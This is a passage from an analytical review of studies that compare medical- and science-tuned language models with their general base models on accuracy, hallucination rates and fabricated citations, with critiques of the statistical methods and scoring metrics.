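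The researchers used the bootstrap to judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. Suppose a test has 265 questions, and only the medical model is right on 24 of them, while only the base model is right on 16. The medical model is then three percentage points ahead. The researchers draw 265 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. They do this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results, which here would be about −2 to +8 points. Because the range includes zero, the comparison counts as a tie.

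The table converts their percentages into numbers of comparisons. Each comparison is one pair of models on one set of questions.

| Questions | Setting | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | No worked examples | 8 | 50 | 31 |
| Medical exams | Three worked examples | 11 | 44 | 34 |
| Clinical notes | No worked examples | 21 | 27 | 27 |
| Clinical notes | Three worked examples | 8 | 5 | 17 |
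| Medical exams | After tuning both models for the test | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | After tuning both models for the test | 5 | 68 | 2 |

The exam rows exclude Med42 because its developers had already trained it on those question sets. The 2024 version gives slightly different percentages for exams with three examples (12.1% wins, 49.8% ties and 38.2% losses), apparently because it averaged the models' rates instead of pooling the comparisons.

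Jeong and colleagues highlight the results on clinical notes with three worked examples in the prompt, where medical models won 26.7% of comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. This is the medical models' worst result in the table, but it is based on only 30 comparisons. Most full-length notes were too long to fit in the prompt with worked examples, so only three question sets remained, two of them about abbreviations. Medical training therefore often made models worse at interpreting doctors' shorthand, but the result is weak evidence about how it affects reading a whole patient record.

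Some of the losses also seem to come from the form of the replies. The scoring program looked for an exact match with the right option and marked a reply wrong if it matched several. When the researchers instead made each model choose among the answer letters, the medical models' record on the same 30 comparisons improved to 10 wins, 7 ties and 13 losses. On exams with three examples, it became 10 wins, 66 ties and 13 losses. It is safer to conclude that medical training rarely helped these models than that it usually harmed them. A tie does not prove that two models are equal, since some exam sets have only 100 to 200 questions.

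The study measures accuracy and does not count hallucinations. Under exact matching, a refusal counts the same as a confident wrong diagnosis. Without worked examples, BioMedGPT-LM-7B scored below its base model on all eight sets of clinical notes, partly because it often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. When the researchers restricted it to the answer letters, guesses replaced its refusals and its score rose. It then beat the base model on four sets, tied on one and lost on three.

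### What tuning for a test adds

The medical models did better after the researchers tuned both models in each pair on a test's own training questions. They then won 14 of 26 comparisons on medical exams and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points.

This result fits the view of K2's developers that a model gains knowledge mainly during continued pretraining and learns to express it during tuning. The medical models may have stored some extra facts that they could not use until they were trained on the question format. Models based on Llama 3 showed gains less often than most of those based on the older Llama 2, perhaps because a newer base model has already learned more medicine. General training collections often include PubMed articles, so continued pretraining may repeat material already used to train the base model.

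On clinical notes, tuning for the test removed nearly all differences between the medical and general models. Both models in each pair did well, and 68 of 75 comparisons were ties. For a hospital that can train a model on its own labelled records, starting from a medical model or a general one would make little difference. Jeong and colleagues used LoRA or other methods that train only part of a model, so full tuning might give different results.

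### Articles compared with instructions

Jeong and colleagues describe all ten models as products of continued pretraining, but the training data varied widely. Some models were trained mainly on articles. Med42 and Clinical-Camel were trained largely on questions, instructions and conversations, which is closer to domain instruction tuning. Regrouping the results for clinical notes by type of training gives a rough comparison of the two.

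| Medical training data | Models | No worked examples: wins / ties / losses | Three worked examples: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly questions, instructions and conversations | Three versions of Med42, Clinical-Camel | 17 / 12 / 3 | 4 / 3 / 5 |
| Articles and clinical guidelines | Two versions of Meditron, BioMistral, BioMedGPT-LM | 2 / 6 / 19 | 3 / 2 / 7 |
| Undisclosed | Two versions of OpenBioLLM | 2 / 9 / 5 | 1 / 0 / 5 |

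Of the 17 wins in the first row, 13 belong to Clinical-Camel and the first Med42, both made from a version of Llama 2 that nobody had tuned to follow instructions. Any instruction tuning, medical or not, would probably have helped that model answer a question without examples, so these 13 wins are not strong support for medical tuning in particular. Jeong and colleagues also warn that the gains in this row may be overestimates.

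The two newer versions of Med42 give a fairer test because their base models already followed instructions. Without worked examples, the Med42 models won 4 comparisons, tied 9 and lost 3. With three examples, they won 2, tied 1 and lost 3. Their training data included medical flashcards. Similar material lowered Qwen's scores on Med-HALT in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, but here it made little difference to accuracy on clinical notes. Both results could be right, because Zhong and colleagues found lower scores mainly in tests where the model had to reject a question or all the familiar options, and tasks using clinical notes seldom require either.

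### How a shared prompt flatters the medical model

Many of these results contradict the developers' claims at release. Jeong and colleagues reviewed the original papers for nine medical model families, two of which handle images. Six of the papers compared the new model with its base model, two partly accounted for the effect of the prompt, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

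To test the effect of prompt choice, the researchers repeated their comparison, giving both models in each pair a prompt chosen to suit the medical one. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel had originally won none of its 11 exam comparisons with Llama 2 and lost 4. In the repeat, it won 6 and lost none.

The best prompt for a medical model can be almost identical to the best prompt for a general one. On one set of clinical questions, Clinical-Camel did best with the word "Question" between pairs of asterisks and an equals sign after it, while Llama 2 did best with three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. The instruction, question and options were the same in both prompts, but the worked examples differed.

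Omitting the statistical test exaggerates the benefit further, because even a tiny lead then counts as a win. The table shows how often medical models won under each procedure when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Questions | Separate prompts, statistical test | Medical model's prompt for both, no statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| Clinical notes | 28.0% | 60.0% |
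| Medical images | 6.3% | 62.5% |

A developer can produce the right-hand column without meaning to mislead anyone, because developers naturally work on the prompt for their own model and then run the older model with the same script. This could also bias tests of hallucination, especially when the scoring program counts a badly formatted reply as false.

The image tests compared LLaVA and Open-Flamingo, general models that accept pictures as well as text, with their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo. Across 16 comparisons without worked examples, the medical versions won 1, tied 12 and lost 3. Ten of these comparisons used sets of 25 questions, where even a large difference could be due to chance, so the many ties are weak evidence of equal performance. After the researchers tuned both models in each pair, Med-Flamingo gained 3.5 points on pathology images, and LLaVA-Med did not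 improve significantly on any set.

Another possible bias is that a medical model may have been trained on the exam questions. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) notes that questions from the US medical licensing exam have been online for years. The study therefore compared biomedical models with general ones on medical data that their developers were unlikely to have used for tuning, and found no overall advantage for the biomedical models. Its models included BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, which Jeong and colleagues also tested, so the two studies are not fully independent.

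### A direct count of medical hallucinations

The current version of Kim and colleagues' study, from November 2025, compares hallucination in seven general models and four medical ones. The median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 18.7 to 31.3 percentage points.

The comparison used the seven tasks in Med-HALT. If each task counts equally, the four that test recall of PubMed records make up more than half of a model's score.

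The medical group includes PMC-LLaMA, trained on biomedical papers, and MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, both tuned on medical questions and instructions. All three are based on Meta's Llama models. The fourth medical model, the newer MedGemma, gave hallucination-free answers 28.6% to 61.9% of the time. Among the general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave hallucination-free answers 87.6% of the time with a plain prompt and more than 97% of the time when asked to reason step by step.

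A different prompt therefore raised even the strongest model's score by about ten points. Kim and colleagues tried several aids, including a system prompt that discouraged models from making things up, a medical retrieval system and internet search. In the study's first version, older models, including the medical ones, often started with poor scores and improved with different aids. Testing a medical model with a single prompt can therefore make it look worse than it would in a well-designed product.

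The first version also scored how closely each reply resembled the question and the correct answer, by comparing the representations that a medical language model computed for each passage. Medical models scored 0.1 to 0.4, while the best general models scored 0.7 to 0.9. Kim and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of weaker medical understanding. But the measure is a poor test of truth, because "low estradiol causes the condition" and "high estradiol causes the condition" would have very similar representations. Half the score also depends on resemblance to the question, which a model can achieve by repeating the question.

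### What the physicians and clinicians reported

Kim and colleagues also had seven people with medical degrees or equivalent expertise examine models' answers about 20 case records from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The annotators marked each hallucination and rated its risk from none to catastrophic.

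They examined five general models and no medical ones, so this part of the study cannot support the claim that specialist models hallucinate more. It does show how much general models differed. The first version gives these rates:

| Model | Ordering events | Laboratory results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
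| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |

GPT-4o's hallucination rate when ordering events was about 100 times that of o1, although OpenAI released both in the same year. The differences between medical and general models were much smaller. These figures warrant some caution because Kim and colleagues note a possible error in the Gemini diagnosis data. The records also date from 2000 to 2018, so the models' training data may have included the cases and their final diagnoses.

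The annotators also found important omissions. In one case, a model left the patient's use of oxycodone and cocaine out of the timeline. In another, it did not mention a very high lactate level, which can mean that tissues are short of oxygen. These omissions could mislead a doctor even if every sentence in the answer were true.

According to the current version, physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge. If that holds more widely, training on medical facts would address only a minority of them. It would do little to prevent errors such as placing a treatment before the symptom when the model was given all the dates.

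Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians in several countries. About 92% said they had encountered a medical hallucination, and about 85% thought such errors could harm patients. Respondents stressed human oversight, training and transparency as safeguards. The survey doesn't show how often hallucinations occur, because a clinician who saw one false statement in a thousand answers would give the same reply as one who sees them every day. It also doesn't show whether specialist tools produce more of them than general ones.

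### Older and weaker base models

The 25-point gap between the groups in Kim and colleagues' study does not show that medical training causes hallucination, because the groups also differed in other ways. PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare come from an early generation of open models, while the general group included some of the strongest commercial models of 2024 and 2025, which benefited from years of further research.

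Measuring the effect of medical tuning requires the base model's score. Suppose 45% of an old base model's answers are free of hallucination, medical tuning raises this to 51%, and a newer general model reaches 77%. Tuning helped by 6 points, but the medical model still scores 26 points below the general one. If the old base model had started at 60%, tuning would have lowered its score by 9 points, and the gap between the medical and general models would still be 26 points.

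In the first version, Kim and colleagues conclude, fairly cautiously, that broad language understanding and reasoning may matter more than specialist data. Their results support this as advice about which of these models to use. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review that repeats their medians, goes further and attributes the gap to training on narrow clinical texts. It argues that such training gives a model strong expectations about a field, while broader training leaves it better able to estimate its own uncertainty. The experiments on new facts make an explanation like this plausible, but the comparison between medical and general models does not test it.

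The review reports that medical models scored 88.7% on general performance and general models 85.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. It concludes that the hallucination gap does not reflect a difference in overall ability. That conclusion seems premature, because a non-significant difference between small groups is not evidence that they are equal. The 88.7% also seems too high for the old medical models in Kim and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-7B, which is newer than the Llama models those models were built on, scored only 62% on MedQA in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. The review's figure probably reflects other models, easier tests or exams that developers had specially trained their models for.

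The review also gives the hallucination gap a *p*-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 times. A test that ranks the eleven models cannot give a value that small, because the four medical models can fill the eleven places in only 330 ways. Even if they took the bottom four, the usual two-sided test would give 2 ÷ 330, or 0.006. Kim and colleagues report 0.012. Several of the models also share a developer or a base model, so they aren't eleven independent pieces of evidence.

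The matched experiment by Zhong and colleagues is the best available check on the size of the effect. Tuning on random medical pairs lowered Qwen's average on the three Med-HALT reasoning tests by 13 points, about half the gap that Kim and colleagues found. The two studies used different models, training data and tasks, so this result can't show how much of that gap tuning explains. But it does show that medical tuning can substantially lower scores on this kind of test, so the age of the base models may not fully explain the gap.

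### Newer medical models

MedGemma offers a better test because its base model, Gemma 3, dates from 2025. In tests that Pan and colleagues designed to make models fail, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, a medical model from researchers in China, had a hallucination rate of 64%, compared with 67% for general models. This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found, but the difference is small, and the comparison is again between groups of models rather than matched pairs.

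The tests in the two studies also differ greatly in difficulty. General models avoided hallucination in about three-quarters of answers on Med-HALT, but in only a third under Pan and colleagues' attacks. A test that most models usually fail leaves less room for one group to score higher than the other. The result still counts against a simple rule that medical models hallucinate more.

MedGemma's training made it less accurate outside medicine than the matching general model, Gemma 3. *2025 MedGemma Technical Report* (hyoo14, 2025), a summary of Google's report on the model, says that MedGemma 27B scored 60.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, compared with 67.5% for Gemma 3 27B. If both models answered every question, the share of wrong answers rose from 32.5% to 39.8%, an increase of more than a fifth. The summary describes the loss of general ability as almost nil, which is more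 accurate for the smaller version. MedGemma 4B scored 47.3% on MMMU, a general test with images, compared with 48.8% for Gemma 3 4B.

MedGemma's drop on MMLU-Pro is a sign of forgetting, but it does not show that the model makes more errors in medicine. MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 on medical questions in Google's own tests. A user might notice the loss when a clinical problem also requires law, statistics or chemistry.

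Comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3 measures the combined effect of several changes, so outsiders can't separate the effect of medical question-answer pairs from that of the other training stages. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, Google trained the text-only 27B version exclusively on medical text and optimised the 27B models to use extra computation for medical reasoning when they answer. Google released the 27B models only in instruction-tuned form.

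Google expects developers to tune MedGemma further for their own tasks, and one result suggests that this can improve accuracy. According to hyoo14's summary, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on questions about synthetic health records from 84.2% to 93.6%, reducing the share it failed to answer correctly by about 60%. The answers were in the records, so the model was learning to use supplied information more reliably. Training for that skill may be much less risky than teaching a model thousands of new medical facts. However, synthetic records are tidier than real ones, and the score again does not separate wrong answers from refusals.

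To find out whether MedGemma's medical training made confident errors more common, researchers would need to give MedGemma and Gemma 3 the same medical questions, choose a prompt for each model separately, and count wrong answers separately from refusals. They should include some questions that no model could answer, since most of the harm from training in the flashcard experiment appeared on such questions. Exam scores and comparisons with Gemini do not measure this effect.

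### Clinical products and general models

Many doctors use finished products, which may combine a language model with search, selected sources and special instructions. One is OpenEvidence, which about 40% of physicians use, by the company's estimate. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, describes it as a model trained on medical literature.

TechTarget reported in June 2026 on a study that compared OpenEvidence and the AI tool from UpToDate, a clinical reference service, with general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The general models did better in all three parts: 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items that measure agreement with expert clinicians, and 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve clinicians judged the answers to the physicians' questions without knowing which system had written them.

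The MedQA results were:

| System | Right | Wrong or unanswered, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97.4% | 13 |
| GPT | 94.2% | 29 |
| Claude | 90.2% | 49 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 52 |
| UpToDate | 88.4% | 58 |

OpenEvidence missed four times as many questions as Gemini but only three more than Claude. The differences among the general models are larger than the difference between Claude, the weakest of them, and OpenEvidence, the better clinical product. Claude and OpenEvidence would count as tied under the method Jeong and colleagues used.

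MedQA is also better suited to general models than to a reference tool. Its questions are public, so any of the models may have learned them in training, and each question has one right answer that needs no citation. A doctor asking about a new guideline may care more about being able to check the source. The 100 real questions are closer to that use, but clinicians' preferences don't measure how many statements are false.

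Spichak describes the study as contested and points to a lack of independent evaluations and of data on whether either kind of system improves patients' health. The study has a larger problem as a test of specialist training, because the products are not matched with the general models in other respects. The products' lower scores could come from an older model, a poor search, cautious instructions or medical tuning. The result is still useful to buyers, who get the whole product.

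The table sets out the comparisons by design.

| Study | Design | Models | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Matched pairs, separate prompts | Ten medical text models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, two image models | Accuracy | Mostly ties or losses for medical models; 1.6-point gain on exams after tuning for the test |
| *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* | Biomedical models and general models on data unlikely to be in their tuning | Includes BioMistral and OpenBioLLM | Performance on medical tasks | No general advantage for biomedical models |
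| Kim and colleagues | Groups with different base models | Seven general, four medical | Hallucination-free answers on Med-HALT | General models better, 76.6% to 51.3% |
| Pan and colleagues | Groups under adversarial testing | MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, general models | Hallucination rate | Medical models slightly better, 64% to 67% |
| hyoo14 | Matched pair | MedGemma 27B, Gemma 3 27B | Accuracy on a general exam | General model better, 67.5% to 60.2% |
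| TechTarget | Finished products and general models | OpenEvidence, UpToDate, Gemini, GPT, Claude | Exam accuracy, agreement with experts, clinicians' ratings | General models better |

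## Science-tuned models compared with their base models

Most of the medical comparisons used exam questions, but students and researchers more often ask a model to explain a topic and name papers about it. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, built SciFactCheck to test that kind of request and ran it on science-tuned models and their base models. They concluded that the science-tuned models were less reliable on every type of error they measured, though the results for individual pairs are more mixed.

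### What the models had to write

SciFactCheck has 2,500 topics, 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. For the first four fields, the researchers collected open-access survey papers with more than 100 citations and used a language model to extract each paper's main topic. The arts and humanities topics come from an online encyclopedia of philosophy.

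Medicine accounts for half of the life sciences topics, or a tenth of the whole test. The sorting is loose, since the topics labelled as medicine include polypropylene and a solid electrolyte. Earth science is not one of the five fields, and Abu Ahmad and colleagues do not report how many topics, if any, concern it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about earth science.

Each model received two prompts per topic. The first asked for a 200-word paragraph containing only factual scientific claims, without naming any studies. The second returned the paragraph to the model and asked for references that support it, with two example references to show the format. The prompts supplied no documents and did not mention the option of giving no references.

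The 18 models include seven science-tuned models and their seven base models. The other four are two chat versions of Llama 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web. The researchers looked for three types of error:

- **Unverifiable claims.** One program, based on FActScore, checks each claim against the survey paper on the topic. VeriScore, which relies on web searches, was too expensive to run on every model, so it covers three of the seven pairs.
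- **Overclaiming.** No program measures this directly, so the researchers used two substitutes. One rates how certain the wording of each sentence is, from 1 to 6. The other is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
- **False citations.** A program looks up each reference in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications.

### The citation score

A reference counts as real if its title closely matches one in CrossRef. The program ignores the authors, year and journal, and does not check whether the publication supports the paragraph. The score, CiteVal, combines two figures:

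precision = real references ÷ references given

recall = real references ÷ 5, up to a maximum of 1

Five is the median number of references that the models gave. CiteVal is the harmonic mean of the two. As long as a model gives no more than five real references, this simplifies to

score = 2 × real references ÷ (references given + 5)

A model that gives five references, two of them real, scores 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. A model that gives one real reference and no false ones scores lower, at 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. A model that gives five real references and five false ones scores 0.67.

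CiteVal therefore rewards guessing, the same fault that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary benchmarks. A model that declines to give references scores zero, the same as one that invents five papers. Adding a doubtful reference raises the expected score whenever its chance of being real is more than half the current score. The model with a score of 0.40 would therefore raise its expected score by adding any reference with more than a 20% chance of being real.

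### Results for the two groups

The first comparison pools the answers of nine general models and seven science-tuned ones, leaving out GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. The table gives the median of each measure.

| Measure | General models | Science-tuned models | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the survey paper | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Claims supported on the web (VeriScore) | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
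| Citation score | 0.182 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Internal confidence (log probability per token) | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |
| Certainty of wording (1 to 6) | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen answer from a general model would beat one from a science-tuned model about 54% of the time at an effect of 0.15, and about 60% of the time at 0.36. All five differences are statistically significant, but with up to 40,000 answers, even a negligible difference would be.

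The largest effect, on internal confidence, depends partly on including the two Llama 2 chat models in the general group. These models are not the direct base of any science-tuned model, and they gave unusually high probabilities to the tokens they generated. Without them, the average gap in log probability shrinks from about 0.03 to 0.01.

### The seven pairs

The matched pairs are better evidence. The table gives average scores, with the base model first.

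| Base model → science-tuned model | Supported by survey paper | Supported on the web | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.604 → 0.629 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.594 → 0.549 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | not measured | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | not measured | 0.274 → 0.164 |
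| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | not measured | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| Tülu 2 7B → SciTülu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | not measured | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tülu 2 70B → SciTülu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.662 → 0.653 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

The citation score fell in all seven pairs. If tuning were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. But the seven models come from four developers, and models with the same training recipe are likely to change in the same way. Counting each developer once, the chance is 1 in 16.

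Support from the survey papers fell clearly in five pairs and hardly changed in the two SciTülu pairs. Support from the web rose for OpenScholar, fell for SciLitLLM 7B and fell slightly for SciTülu 70B.

The web scores, however, are a poor measure of accuracy because they also depend on length. VeriScore has the same form as the citation score, with a target of 19 claims. Multiplying a model's score by its average number of claims plus 19, then halving the result, gives a rough count of its supported claims. SciLitLLM 7B wrote about 14 claims per paragraph, of which about 9 (64%) were supported. Its base model wrote about 17, of which about 11 (63%) were supported. The same calculation gives 63% for OpenScholar and 62% for its base model, and 69% for both 70-billion-parameter models. In all three pairs, tuning seems to have affected the amount the model wrote more than the share of its claims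 that were supported.

Length probably also explains part of SciLitLLM's drop on the survey measure, which gives very short paragraphs lower scores. It cannot explain S1-Base's drop, because S1-Base made more claims than its base models. By a similar estimate, S1-Base 32B made about 18 supported and 12 unsupported claims per paragraph, compared with 16 and 8 for Qwen3 32B. This is one of the study's clearest signs that a tuned model makes more unsupported claims.

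A claim may be true even if the single source it is checked against doesn't support it. Sonar had the lowest survey support of the 18 models (0.580), although it can search the web and had the highest citation score.

### Fewer references, and fewer false ones

Citation scores fell, but the number of references also changed, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models invented more papers. The table gives averages per prompt, again with the base model first. The counts of false references are rough estimates because they apply the formula above as if every answer were average.

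| Science-tuned model | References given | False references (estimated) | Declined or none found, out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B | 9.3 → 5.7 | 6.4 → 4.0 | 5 → 21 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 8.0 → 5.6 | 6.4 → 4.5 | 1 → 230 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 5.7 → 5.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 1 → 40 |
| S1-Base 8B | 12.5 → 5.9 | 10.1 → 5.0 | 3 → 110 |
| S1-Base 32B | 7.7 → 5.7 | 5.3 → 4.5 | 3 → 304 |
| SciTülu 7B | 1.1 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 0.2 | 1,223 → 91 |
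| SciTülu 70B | 5.1 → 2.1 | 3.6 → 1.5 | 7 → 7 |

Every science-tuned model gave fewer references than its base model, and six of the seven apparently gave fewer false ones. Five also declined more often, although some of these may be replies in which the program found no reference. The citation score fell because the models also gave fewer real references, and CiteVal gives no credit for leaving out a false one.

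The share of references that exist, which may matter most to a reader, seems to have clearly fallen only for S1-Base 32B, from 31% in its base model to about 22%. In most of the other pairs, any change is too small to detect with these estimates. Science tuning therefore made the models less useful as a source of references, but it did not generally make them invent more. Most of the references from both kinds of model were false.

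SciTülu 7B, by contrast, scored 0.013 because it often repeated the two example references from the prompt. The researchers counted these answers as giving no references. Its base model also often repeated the examples.

The paragraphs give almost no information about abstention. Across all 18 models and 45,000 prompts, only 20 paragraphs counted as refusals or contained no checkable claims. All the topics were real and most were well studied, so a model seldom had reason to decline. These paragraphs therefore can't show whether a model has lost the ability to recognise nonsense questions, as Qwen partly did after training on medical flashcards.

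### Less sure but more assertive

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that the science-tuned models are less confident internally but use more assertive language. They suggest that tuning teaches a model the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge to justify it. In the next table, token probability is the typical probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, calculated from the published log probabilities.

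| Science-tuned model | Token probability | Certainty of wording (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B | 70% → 69% | 4.787 → 4.793 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 89% → 84% | 4.782 → 4.747 |
| S1-Base 8B | 91% → 87% | 4.850 → 4.912 |
| SciTülu 7B | 85% → 80% | 4.765 → 4.821 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 89% → 90% | 4.807 → 4.791 |
| S1-Base 32B | 86% → 90% | 4.833 → 4.853 |
| SciTülu 70B | 81% → 84% | 4.793 → 4.802 |

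Internal confidence fell in the four pairs with eight billion parameters or fewer and rose in the three larger pairs. Wording became more assertive in five of the seven pairs, but OpenScholar's change is small enough to be due to chance. Only S1-Base 8B and SciTülu 7B clearly became both less confident internally and more assertive in wording, so this pattern does not hold for science-tuned models in general.

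The changes in wording are also tiny. The largest is 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 6, which a reader would be unlikely to notice. The prompt may have left little room for a difference, because it instructed every model to give only factual claims, which discouraged hedging.

Token probability is a poor measure of a model's confidence in a fact because it also depends on wording. A model may have high confidence that penicillin kills bacteria but split probability between "kills" and "destroys", which lowers the probability of whichever word it writes. A tuned model that has learned a wider range of phrasing would appear less confident for the same reason.

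### How far people agreed with the checkers

The researchers also had people check some of the results, covering 958 claims on 50 topics. Two volunteers per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, decided whether each claim was specific enough to check scientifically. If it was, they judged whether the survey paper and the web search results supported it.

Agreement was only fair. The researchers report it as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

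kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The volunteers agreed on 72% of their judgements about whether a claim was supported. They would have agreed on about 60% by chance, so kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.40, or 0.30. Kappa was 0.29 for whether a claim was worth checking. They disagreed, for example, on the claim that silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants, with no comparison given. Both volunteers in a field considered a claim checkable in only 654 of the 958 cases.

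The programs did worse. VeriScore matched the volunteers' judgements 69% of the time, a kappa of 0.27. The volunteers had relied mainly on the search results that VeriScore had retrieved, so this figure may be too high. The survey-based measure matched the volunteers' judgements 61% of the time, against about 59% expected by chance, a kappa of 0.05.

Only the survey measure covers all seven pairs, and it provides most of the evidence that tuning harms the paragraphs. Those results could still be right despite the measure's weak agreement with people. If its errors are random and equally common for both models in a pair, they would make a real difference look smaller without creating a false one. But the scores could also have fallen for reasons other than accuracy, such as how closely a model's details happen to match those in one survey paper. The human check cannot rule this out, because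 all 958 claims came from GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, neither of which is science-tuned.

Agreement was better in the life sciences, where the human check used only topics labelled as medicine. In that field, the volunteers' kappa for support was 0.57, compared with 0.06 in arts and humanities, and VeriScore's kappa with the volunteers was 0.32. Medical claims may be easier to settle than philosophical ones, and a version of SciFactCheck limited to medicine would probably give more reliable results. Abu Ahmad and colleagues do not report results for individual pairs on medical topics alone.

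The citation check is more reliable. A person and the program agreed on whether the publication exists for 104 of 115 references from Llama 3.1 8B and SciTülu 7B. The program accepted 8 of the 81 false references as real. At that rate, Qwen3 8B, which gives about ten false references per answer, would get credit for about one of them per answer, so the score slightly favours models that give long lists. The researchers also used these 115 references to choose how closely a title must match, so accuracy on new references could be lower.

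### How well matched the pairs are

Some of the pairs differ in more than science training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SciLitLLM*, started from the version of Qwen2.5 without instruction tuning. They continued its pretraining on textbooks and papers, then tuned it on about 160,000 science instructions and three million general ones. SciFactCheck compares the resulting model with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The comparison therefore also reflects differences in general instruction tuning, and Alibaba's may well have been better.

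In tests Li and colleagues ran before instruction tuning, continued pretraining raised average accuracy on four sets of science questions from 56.2% to 58.8% for the 7B model and from 67.9% to 69.3% for the 14B model. SciLitLLM may therefore have gained knowledge that does not appear in its SciFactCheck paragraphs. Its pretraining filter removed text of low educational value, including reference lists. This could have made it worse at recalling references, but its citation scores fell less than those of S1-Base.

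The SciTülu models are much closer to their base models. In *SciRIFF*, Wadden, Shi and colleagues (2024) further trained Tülu 2, a general instruction-tuned model based on Llama 2, on about 35,000 science examples and the same number of general ones as replay data. Nearly all the science tasks require the model to extract, summarise or judge something in a supplied text. On nine such tasks kept out of training, the average score rose from 36.7 to 47.0 for the 7B model and from 47.6 to 50.7 for the 70B model. General ability barely changed, but without the replay data, the 7B model's general score fell from 47.8 to 33.3.

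SciFactCheck gives SciTülu no text to work from, which may explain why support for its paragraphs stayed the same. In the tests by Wadden and colleagues, SciTülu 7B became much better at finding the sentences in a supplied paper that support an answer, but in SciFactCheck it became worse at naming papers from memory. Training that rewards a model for taking its answer from the prompt might also encourage it to copy example references, although Tülu 2 7B already did so.

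OpenScholar is a special case because its developers built it to work with a search system, which covers 45 million papers (Asai, He et al., 2024). It retrieves passages, drafts an answer with citations, criticises the draft and revises it. The developers report that its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, while GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78–90% of its citations.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute OpenScholar's higher web score to retrieval, but it is unclear whether they ran its search system. They describe SciFactCheck as closed-book, and the prompts contained no passages. A citation score of 0.327, with only about three in ten references real, would also be surprising for a model copying references from a collection of real papers. They probably tested the tuned model alone. If so, the result shows how a model trained to rely on documents performs without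 them, and is not evidence against the complete system.

### Possible causes

Abu Ahmad and colleagues list several possible reasons for the lower scores but tested none of them. Tuning may have overwritten old knowledge or taught the models to guess, as in the experiments on new facts, and scientific papers contain errors and outdated claims. Another possible reason is knowledge overshadowing, in which a model gives a much-discussed association instead of the correct answer. The paper also cites Harry Collins and Simon Thorne's argument that language models lack the unwritten knowledge that scientists pick up from one another, but any such limit would apply equally to the base models and so cannot explain why the tuned ones did worse.

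The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for tuning method, choice of texts or the mix of data. Grouping the pairs by type of training suggests that the tuning method may matter. SciLitLLM and S1-Base had continued pretraining on scientific texts, and support from the survey papers fell in all four of their pairs, with effect sizes of 0.24 to 0.30. OpenScholar and SciTülu had only supervised fine-tuning, and their effects ranged from a very slight gain to a fall of 0.09.

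This suggests that domain instruction tuning alone did little harm to the paragraphs. The evidence is weak because each group contains only two families of models, and they differ in other ways. S1-Base's training, for instance, also included reinforcement learning. Separating the effects would take a controlled experiment on one base model.

Overlap between the training data and the test is unlikely to explain the result. Scientific training collections may well contain some of the survey papers that the checker used as its source, but that overlap should have helped the tuned models.

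### Related comparisons

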